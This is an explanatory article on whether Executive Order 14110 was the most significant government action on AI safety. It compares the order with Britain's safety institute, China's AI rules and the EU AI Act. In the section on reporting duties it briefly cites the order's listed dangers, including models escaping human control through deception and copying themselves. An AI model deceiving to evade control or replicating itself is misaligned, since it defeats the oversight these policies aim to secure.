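# The White House claim that Executive Order 14110 was the most significant government action on AI safety

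## What the White House said on 30 October 2023, and what the order required

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). The order required US federal agencies to write standards for testing AI systems, guard against fraud and discrimination, study how AI would affect jobs, and make the developers of the largest AI models report to the government. Biden signed it two days before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety, while the European Union was still negotiating its own AI law. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

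On the day of the signing, the White House claimed that no government had ever done anything as strong or as significant for AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Biden and his staff made this claim several times that day, in different words and about different things, so whether it is true depends partly on the version.

### The wording of the claim

Speaking in the East Room on 30 October 2023, just before he signed Executive Order 14110, President Biden called it the "most significant action" any government, anywhere, had ever taken on AI safety, security and trust, according to the White House transcript. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called it the "strongest set of actions any government in the world has ever taken" on those subjects, in a statement that MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, carried the same day.

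Biden's claim that the order was the most significant action differs from Reed's claim that it was the strongest. A strong measure binds people and has consequences for those who ignore it, while a significant one may change what companies and other governments do without binding anyone. A critic who thought the order was influential but unenforceable could accept Biden's claim and reject Reed's.

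The fact sheet that the White House released that day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains two more superlatives, both narrower. The first introduces the chapter on safety and security and calls its contents the "most sweeping actions ever taken to protect Americans" from AI's potential risks. Only the second, which became the most quoted line of the day, makes a comparison with other governments. It calls a group of measures "the most significant actions ever taken by any government" for progress in AI safety as a field of work.

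That second sentence ends a single bullet point and begins "Together, these are". The bullet covers three pieces of work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, would set standards for testing AI before release. The Department of Homeland Security would apply them to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and set up an advisory board. That department and the Department of Energy would address AI's threats to infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The requirement that AI companies report to the government, which most people took to be the main part of the order, is in the previous bullet. "Together" could be read generously to include it, but the page layout makes that reading less likely, as does the phrase "advance the field", which fits standards and testing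 tools better than legal duties.

News reports applied the fact sheet's sentence to the whole order, although it covered only the work on standards and threats. In the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* it describes the whole announcement, and Information Age's *Biden signs executive order on AI development* applies it to the order by name. ITV News' *US government announces 'most significant actions ever taken' on AI safety* (2023) does the same and credits the words to Reed, whose statement was different. The Washington Times (2023) cut Reed's own line off after "ever taken", so the claim was no longer limited to any subject. Applying the fact sheet's sentence to the whole order only slightly misrepresented the White House, since Biden said much the same about the order that afternoon. But Biden's sentence or Reed's is a more accurate source for the White House's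 claim about the whole order.

Every version of the claim that mentions other governments uses "ever taken" or similar wording, which compares the order only with what governments had done by 30 October 2023. A bill still under negotiation therefore did not count, however strict its text. But the same reading makes the claim harder to support, because most of what Biden signed was instructions for agencies to carry out over the following months, and much of the action was still a plan that day.

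### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Fortune (2023) wrote that such a directive "can be enforced as law", and a senior official told reporters that this one "has the force of law", as CBS News reported in *What Biden's executive order on AI does and means*. These descriptions are right in that agencies must obey the order. But a president can only use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and an order cannot create a new offence, a new regulator with its own statute, or a new budget. A later president can also revoke it, as Gizmodo pointed out at the time.

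The order's wording reflects these limits. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2023), repeatedly uses phrases such as "consistent with applicable law" and "available appropriations". Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulators, which Congress has partly insulated from presidential control. The order only encourages these regulators to act "as they deem appropriate" on matters within their remit, such as the safety of critical infrastructure. Andrews's *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI* quotes Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who described the order as "aimed at directing federal agencies". Biden needed authority from a statute to impose requirements directly on private companies.

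Some outlets also wrongly reported that this was the first US executive order on AI, including CNBC in the headline *Biden Issues U.S.′ First AI Executive Order* (2023) and Tech.co in *White House Gets “Aggressive” on AI With First Executive Order*. Trump had signed two in his first term: Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in February 2019, and Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), in December 2020. Biden's fact sheet also mentions an order from earlier in 2023 that told agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination. Andrews more accurately called the October order the federal government's first comprehensive action on AI.

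### The duty to report

Section 4.2 of the order placed obligations on private companies through the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from them. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the East Room audience that governments use the Act "in the most urgent of moments", and gave wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines as examples.

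The order required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". It defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that is useful in many settings and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster, including private individuals, also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

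Model developers had more to hand over, and had to do so "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that amount to the model itself), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The order defined red-teaming as testing in which testers "adopt adversarial methods" to find flaws in a system, such as harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse it. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events,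 and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will turn out dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Commerce was to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until it did, these lines applied:

| What | Reporting line |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
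| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

An operation here is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A cluster exactly at the third line, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs get less than the theoretical maximum out of their chips. If a company managed 40 per cent, a 30-day run would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 line, and the company would have to report on the model. If the same run stopped after 20 days, the total would be about 6.9 × 10^25, and the company would not have to report on the model, though it would still have to report the cluster.

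If the 20-day model had learned mainly from DNA or protein sequences, its limit would have been a thousand times lower, and the run would have passed it in about 42 minutes. The drafters evidently worried that a fairly small model could be dangerous in biology.

The example also shows that the measure was blunt. Two models on either side of 10^26 operations might have nearly the same abilities, and under the interim rule a general model of modest size was exempt from the duty even if it met every part of the written definition. The advantage was that a company could apply the test before training began, using simple arithmetic.

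Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person rented their machines to train a large model that might help in cyberattacks. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. Biden based these requirements on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

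Lawyers and politicians soon asked whether the Defense Production Act gave the president enough authority for the first branch. The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order did not identify which of the act's powers it used. The most relevant, Covington said, seemed to be the power to obtain information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Opponents doubted that even this power applied. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Rounds added that Congress had not necessarily made the act to regulate AI. If Covington identified the right provision, it supports a demand for information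 fairly well but would be a poor basis for anything more, such as keeping a model off the market.

### Did companies have to prove their systems safe?

Biden went further, saying the order would make companies prove "that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used". Taken literally, that is how governments regulate new medicines, which can't be sold until an official has reviewed the maker's evidence and approved them.

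Section 4.2 required companies to submit reports but did not require anyone in government to respond. It gave Commerce no standard for failing a model and no power to refuse or delay a release. At first, companies did not have to test their models either. The interim rule covered only red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no results on that to report.

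Biden's next sentence in the East Room was closer to the order's text. Proving, he explained, meant that companies must tell the government about their large systems and share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 required companies to do both, but it did not require the tests to be independent. NIST's guidelines were meant to help developers run red-team tests themselves, and the reporting duty does not mention an outside tester. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in Texas Public Radio's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023), a report by the national network NPR, that "the companies can't grade their own homework". Under section 4.2 companies could still assess their own systems, though NIST would help to define the tests and the government would see the results.

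A speech that the US Department of Commerce published the same week was more exact. It described the order as directing the department to ask developers "to disclose" their red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures. This was still a real change, because the leading AI companies had only made voluntary promises in July 2023. The order entitled the government to learn about a very large training run while the company was still planning it.

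It was less clear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. White House officials told NPR that they had some means of enforcement within the president's authority, but that regulation had to come from Congress. Gizmodo's reporter could not tell how far agencies would go to punish firms that fell short. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus told the BBC that the order had "some - though probably not enough - teeth".

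### The rest of the order

The reporting duty is a small part of the order, which ran to nearly 20,000 words by Scientific American's count. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities. The Department of Energy was to build tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies that fund life science would make funding conditional on the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. Commerce would write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Other parts dealt with bias in housing, benefits and criminal justice, with harm to patients, with job losses, with visas for skilled immigrants, and with the government's buying and use of AI. The instruction on critical infrastructure was perhaps the nearest thing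 to future regulation. Once Homeland Security had added AI safety guidance to its guidelines for operators, the White House was to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of them mandatory.

The order's breadth is the best argument for Reed's version of the claim, which refers to a "set of actions". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who favours regulating AI, called the order "really, really big" in Scientific American, referring to both its likely impact and its length. But much of the list consists of guidance, reports and plans. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University complained to NPR that the order did not specifically mandate enforcement against discriminatory AI in hiring, even though using AI in hiring was already standard practice among employers. Andrews reported that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still expected the order to have a "profound" effect on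 private companies, partly because of what the government would demand of its suppliers.

### What the White House left to Congress

Neither Biden nor his staff presented the order as sufficient. The White House wrote at the end of the fact sheet that "more action will be required" and promised to work with Congress on bipartisan legislation. Biden said twice in the East Room that "we still need Congress to act."

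The specific laws Biden then asked for were privacy laws that would stop technology companies collecting children's personal data, ban advertising targeted at children, and limit the data that companies gather on everyone else. He praised Schumer's work on AI legislation and was to meet Schumer's bipartisan group of senators the next day. But he did not ask in the speech for a power to approve or block AI models, which the government would have needed to make companies "prove" their models were safe. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, said in Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* that his calls for privacy laws were "unlikely to be answered", because the two parties agreed that Congress should act but could not agree on how.

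## The comparison with Britain's summit and safety institute

Four days before Biden signed the order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made a similar claim about his own country. He was about to host the AI Safety Summit, the first large international meeting on the subject. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*) said that Britain was "doing far more than other countries to keep you safe". His government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which he called "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world", and would set up "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to test new models.

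Sunak's answer to the risks was "not to rush to regulate". He doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand, so he wanted people inside government who could test it first. He also complained that only the companies were testing their models, and said the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Zients used almost the same phrase in Washington a few days later. Both governments saw the same problem, but the White House told companies to share their test results, while Sunak wanted the state to do some of the testing itself.

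### From the signing to the end of the summit

Vice President Kamala Harris stood beside Biden at the signing on Monday 30 October. A Financial Times column (2023) quoted her as saying that America could build a global consensus on AI "in a way that no other country can". She then flew to London. Her press secretary had announced on the day of Sunak's speech that Harris would give a "major policy speech" there (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*).

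The summit opened at Bletchley Park on Wednesday 1 November. That afternoon, Vice President Harris announced a United States AI Safety Institute in a speech at the American embassy, 50 miles away (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She said the administration intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy". She also argued for a wider definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples included a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

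Her definition affects how the two countries compare. If safety includes harms like these, the order's provisions on discrimination, benefits and criminal justice count towards the White House's claim, and nothing Sunak announced that week was as broad. If safety mainly means preventing disasters from the most advanced models, those provisions don't count, and the two governments' actions look much closer in significance.

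At Bletchley, meanwhile, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates about the American institute. She said countries had to cooperate on global problems but "we will compete as nations", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). When Sunak received Harris in Downing Street later that day, he called her speech "incredibly significant", according to the transcript in *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023).

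Harris joined the summit on Thursday 2 November, when a smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that he and Harris had made this possible by founding the two institutes.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Most of it concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned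 the problem of keeping AI systems under human control.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not require governments to pass laws or companies to disclose anything.

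The harshest verdict came from *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It called the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and found no advance on the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted in 2021. That is fair criticism of the commitments, but the declaration addressed a newer subject, catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while the UNESCO recommendation covered the ethics of AI in general. The signatories included China, which Sunak had invited despite advice to leave it out.

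But China's participation had limits. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries, Fortune (2023) reported. The governments that signed up to the testing agreement on the second day were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. The Lowy Institute's article rated this agreement above the declaration because it might give public bodies real access to models, but warned that its success depended entirely on the companies' cooperation.

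Governments at the summit also agreed to nominate experts for a report on the science of AI risk, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France offered to host further summits.

### The two institutes at their start

Britain could found the first institute partly because it already had the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that the taskforce became the institute, keeping its research team and its chair, Ian Hogarth. By then the taskforce had spent four months building what the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes as the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the most advanced models. The researchers also got priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers.

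The American institute was still a plan when Harris said in London that she and Biden "have established" it. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) used the future tense, saying that NIST would set it up to support the work the order had given Commerce. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) listed guidelines, tools, benchmarks and red-teaming among the institute's tasks. In February 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director.

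Funding for the US institute took even longer. Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million in March 2024, and until then officials had given few details of how the institute would work or who would pay for it, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a repost of a VentureBeat article. The institute could draw on NIST's staff of about 3,400 and its long experience of writing standards. But NIST was itself short of money, and its overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent in the same fiscal year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

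At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was about $120 million, or twelve times the American sum. The annual gap is harder to calculate because, although the British government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, its founding paper gives no annual figure and makes the money conditional on continued need. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found that the United States had announced less for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. The group called the American funding "middling at best" even when spread over the years it covered.

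So Sunak's statement about spending looks right if it refers to these bodies. But he gave no figures for other countries, and comparing two institutes leaves out spending by other agencies, such as the US Department of Energy's spending on tools for testing models. Some of the taskforce's £100 million may also have gone to work other than safety, since its original job included finding new uses for AI in public services.

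Britain's head start counts most against the narrowest version of the White House's claim, the fact sheet's sentence about advancing "the field of AI safety". That sentence covered standards, tests and the study of AI threats, which was close to the British taskforce's work. On 30 October Britain had a research team, a budget and promises of access from leading companies, while NIST had an instruction to write guidelines. The White House could still point to the number of departments involved and the plan to apply NIST's standards to critical infrastructure, but Britain was ahead on testing.

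By 2 November Sunak was telling reporters that Britain was "ahead of I think any other country in developing the capabilities and tools" needed to keep people safe, Bloomberg reported. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than his remark a week earlier about doing "far more" than everyone else. It also doesn't contradict Biden, because one country could lead in testing while another took the most significant action overall.

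### Did the United States upstage Britain?

Many people in London thought the Americans had spoiled Sunak's event. "The US definitely cut across the summit," Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg. He called the timing "insensitive", because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. *Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reported that Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the embassy on the first day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London firm Builder.ai, told Reuters that this "undermines the core focus here".

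In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, an article for the news outlet GZERO, Nover thought that Biden had, to some extent. Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that Downing Street deserved credit for a great event, but that the White House had produced the most detailed policy prescriptions on AI "at the executive level, in US history". This praise is more modest than Biden's because it compares the order only with earlier American ones.

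Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans for an institute months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said much the same about the other policies. When asked whether Washington had stolen his thunder, Sunak answered "actually the opposite", according to a Politico report that the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reproduces. He said he was pleased that Biden had chosen that moment to release the order. The law firm Linklaters (2023) treated the order as the most striking example of the momentum behind the summit. Fortune's writer couldn't see how anyone had lost, since the two institutes would collaborate.

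These replies explain the institute better than they explain the speech. Advance notice does not explain why Harris spoke in London while the delegates were at Bletchley, which Bloomberg reported she did to get more press attention. Several officials told Politico that she had pushed colleagues to finish the order so she could tout it on the trip. Her aides said she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. The timing was evidently deliberate, though it may not have been meant unkindly. But if the British official was right about the months of notice, Sunak's government already knew that a second institute was coming when he promised the "world's first" one.

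### What each side could do

It is hard to tell from a crowded week of announcements which action was more significant, but the Financial Times column judged that the order would prove "far more consequential than the worthy but toothless Bletchley Declaration". The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, because it is with the weaker of the two things Sunak had to offer.

The column's judgement is hard to dispute if the order is compared only with the declaration. Under the order, the government could demand information from the companies that built most of the world's leading models, including plans for models that did not exist yet. The declaration gave nobody such a right, but it had wider international reach. Biden could not order a Chinese developer in China to report to the Commerce Department, and an American president acting alone could not have produced a text on catastrophic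 risk that China signed. The value of that reach depended on what the signatories did next.

The institute is a better match for the order, because its staff could examine a model directly, while Commerce at first had to rely on whatever tests a company had run. British evaluators could use secret knowledge that a company would not have to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they needed the company's permission. White & Case's *Guardians of the AI Galaxy* (2023) reports that seven firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised to work with the institute on testing new models before release. These promises were voluntary, so the firms could have stopped cooperating.

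Menon thought Britain would have to start regulating soon if it wanted to stay ahead, but the government had no plans to do so. Its AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said there would be no AI bill in the next session of Parliament, and the safety institute's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not declare any system "safe". If its staff had found that a new model could help an amateur make a weapon, they could have warned ministers and the developer, but the company would still have decided whether to release the model. In the United States, the order would have required the company to report such a result if its own testers had found it, but it also gave officials no power to block the release.

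## The comparison with binding law in Europe and China

China's government already had the power to decide whether companies could release chatbots to the public. On 31 August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order, the search company Baidu released its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the Chinese public. TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reports that Baidu had first filed details of its algorithms with the government and was in the first batch of companies to get permission. The generative AI rules behind this approval had taken effect two weeks before the release.

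The EU had nothing comparable in force when Executive Order 14110 was signed on 30 October 2023. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the member states had agreed on their negotiating position in December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. They were still negotiating with the European Parliament when the order was signed, and reached a provisional deal only on 9 December. Some commentary made the Act sound further along than it was. For example, the risk analysis firm RANE wrote soon after the signing that the Act "issues binding regulations" and was pending final approval, although the negotiators had not yet agreed on a text.

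The White House compared the order with actions "ever taken", which that day included China's rules but not the EU's pending bill. In July, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had published *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. Its summary described Beijing as "leading the way in AI regulation" (Sheehan, 2023). In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) called China the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI.

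### What China already required

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, drafted three sets of rules in three years. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. According to Sheehan, these rules let users switch off algorithmic recommendations and gave them a right to an explanation when an algorithm seriously affected their interests. They also required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. That requirement followed a public outcry caused by a magazine article about the dangers facing food delivery riders. Companies also had to "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to match mainstream values.

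The second set, in force from 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the regulator's term for AI that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Under the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must:

- verify their users' real identities;
- review what users enter and what the system produces, and report illegal material to the authorities;
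- mark all generated content in a way that doesn't disturb the user, and label it visibly if it might mislead the public;
- prompt anyone who edits a face or voice to get that person's consent;
- assess the security of tools that generate faces or voices, or content touching on national security or the nation's image.

App stores must check that deep synthesis services comply, and can remove those that don't. If officials find a serious security risk, they can demand that a provider stop registering users. Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file with the government. In June 2023 the regulator published a list of 41 such filings, including those for a customer service system from the delivery company Meituan and a large model from Baidu, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service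 providers* (2023).

The third set was the generative AI rules under which Baidu released ERNIE Bot. Developers had to register their models and carry out security assessments before release, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges (2025)*, an academic comparison of AI rules in five jurisdictions. Officials could order a provider to suspend its service if it refused to correct a violation or if the violation was serious.

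This comes much closer than section 4.2 of the order does to Biden's promise that companies would have to prove their systems safe before anyone could use them. But "safe" had a particular meaning in China. The German broadcaster DW (2023) noted that chatbots had to "adhere to the core values of socialism" and that ERNIE users couldn't get certain information. Sheehan traces both earlier sets of rules to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content. The deep synthesis provisions contain nothing on biological weapons or on models that copy themselves, two of the dangers for which the order required test results.

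Whether China had already done more depends on what counts as AI safety. If the term means preventing disasters from the most capable models, the order addressed the subject more directly than the Chinese rules. On Harris's broader definition, China's rules on labeling deepfakes and protecting delivery riders should also count. If the White House counts the order's civil rights provisions as AI safety, it can't fairly exclude those rules.

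The Chinese rules bound many more companies than the order did and came with penalties, so Reed's claim that the order was the "strongest" is harder to defend here than Biden's "most significant." In support of Biden's claim, the order applied to the American companies then building most of the leading models, and Chinese regulators had little power over those companies. ChatGPT, for example, was banned in China.

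### The order and the EU AI Act side by side

EU politicians also made large claims when they reached a deal on the AI Act in December. In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, President Ursula von der Leyen called the Act the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework" on AI worldwide. The word "comprehensive" makes that claim reasonable, because China had regulated particular kinds of AI one at a time. In the same statement, the Commission predicted that the EU's new AI Office, together with national authorities, would be the first body in the world to enforce binding rules on AI. That is wrong, because China's regulator was already enforcing such rules.

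The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Spam filters and most other systems face no new obligations. Systems that screen job applicants, control access to education or help run water and power supplies are "high-risk", and their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act bans a few uses. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

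| | The order | The EU AI Act as agreed in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A president's instruction, resting on existing statutes | A law that applies directly in every member state, once formally adopted |
| Whom it binds | Federal agencies, plus developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Providers of AI systems in the EU market, wherever they are based, and users in the EU, including public bodies |
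| Banned uses | None | Social scoring, manipulation that defeats free will, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and several others |
| Line for the largest models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| Duties on their developers | Report training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming | Test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against attack, report serious incidents and energy efficiency |
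| Penalties | None of its own | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Start | Reporting rules due within 90 days, and most agency tasks within about a year | Bans 6 months after entry into force, general-purpose models after 12, most other rules after 24 |
| How to undo it | A later president's signature | Another EU law, which Parliament and Council must both agree |

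The Act has limits too. It exempts purely military systems and those used only for research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reached Council and Parliament agreement on AI Act*. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists cases in which police may still use live facial recognition, such as a search for a kidnapping victim or a specific terrorist threat. But the Act applies to AI providers regardless of their location, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Strikes Political Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), so an American company selling in Europe has to comply.

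The EU set its computing threshold ten times lower than the order's. The 20-day training run in the earlier example, which stopped short of the order's threshold, would cross the EU's in about three days and bring the model under the Act's stricter duties. The EU's threshold is also less rigid. Under Article 51 of the final text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but the Commission can also put a model below it in the same class because of what it can do.

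The fines are substantial for a big company because the higher of the two amounts applies. A firm with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned use. It could pay up to €300 million for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act.

Trump revoked the order in a single day with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Amending the EU's AI Act takes longer. In 2026, the Council settled its position on amendments in March and reached a deal with Parliament in May, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

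### The case that an order is weaker than a law

RANE made this case most fully. Its analysts wrote that the order "lacks binding impact", that Congress might not fund parts of it, and that a Republican winner of the 2024 election could scrap it. They noted that the EU's bill came with enforcement and fines, and that it would cover existing AI systems as well as new ones, while the order would leave existing systems on the market. The American Security Project, in *Biden’s AI Safety Plan*, also said that most of the order's initiatives needed funding and support from legislators. Journalists at The Markup, in *The Problems Biden’s AI Order Must Address* (2023), saw the lack of any comprehensive federal AI law as the order's main limit.

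Two writers for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, went further, arguing that an executive order binds only the executive branch, unlike the EU's Act, and that this one mostly continued what the government was already doing. The first point is true of most of the order. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, likewise classifies the order as applying primarily to government, and China's deep synthesis provisions as applying primarily to the private sector. But section 4.2 imposes a reporting duty on companies, and the CEPA article itself mentions, a few lines after making this point, that companies must share their safety test results.

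The order was weak because Congress had passed no law giving Biden AI powers comparable to those of Chinese officials, not because it was an executive measure. China's rules also came from the executive, but they rested on broader statutes, including laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, that let officials punish companies and suspend services.

Experts who spoke to Scientific American worried about whether agencies would carry out Executive Order 14110. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than half of the actions required by earlier executive orders on AI. He also warned that the government lacked technical staff, since under one per cent of new AI PhDs took government jobs. His Stanford colleague Jennifer King wanted legislation covering the private sector. All the experts the magazine consulted still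 thought the order was a meaningful step forward.

Gary Marchant of Arizona State University described how the order could have effects beyond its narrow legal reach. The government buys a great deal of AI, and if it requires certain standards in what it buys, suppliers will probably build them into the products they sell to everyone. That could make the order significant despite its limited legal force, but it depends on agencies writing the standards and keeping them.

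### Replies: speed, and help for Europe

Alan Charles Raul and Alexandra Mushka, lawyers at Sidley Austin, defended the order in *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy* (2024), arguing that its requirements would almost certainly be in force before the EU had adopted and implemented its AI Act. American agencies had to meet many of their deadlines by the end of 2024. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems would apply 24 months after it entered into force, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks would apply after 36 months.

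Raul and Mushka also thought the order's approach was more adaptable. The EU drafted its bill before ChatGPT existed and had to rework it for general-purpose models during negotiations. Biden's order left the details to agencies, which could update them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which they described as a possible "fail-safe" if the government ever needed to intervene more forcefully, although the act was a doubtful basis for doing so.

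Raul and Mushka were right that the order took effect before the EU's Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first bans were not due until early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked the order. For 15 months the United States had rules for the largest models while the EU had none that applied, but a company planning further ahead than that had more reason to prepare for the European rules. The order also came earlier only than the EU's rules, since China had been enforcing its own since 2022.

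Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, valued the order for its effect on other governments. In *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (2023), he accepted that it was "not the U.S. version of the AI Act", because it was not legislation and had to work within existing powers. But he saw it as a move towards enforceable requirements, whereas the promises of July had been voluntary.

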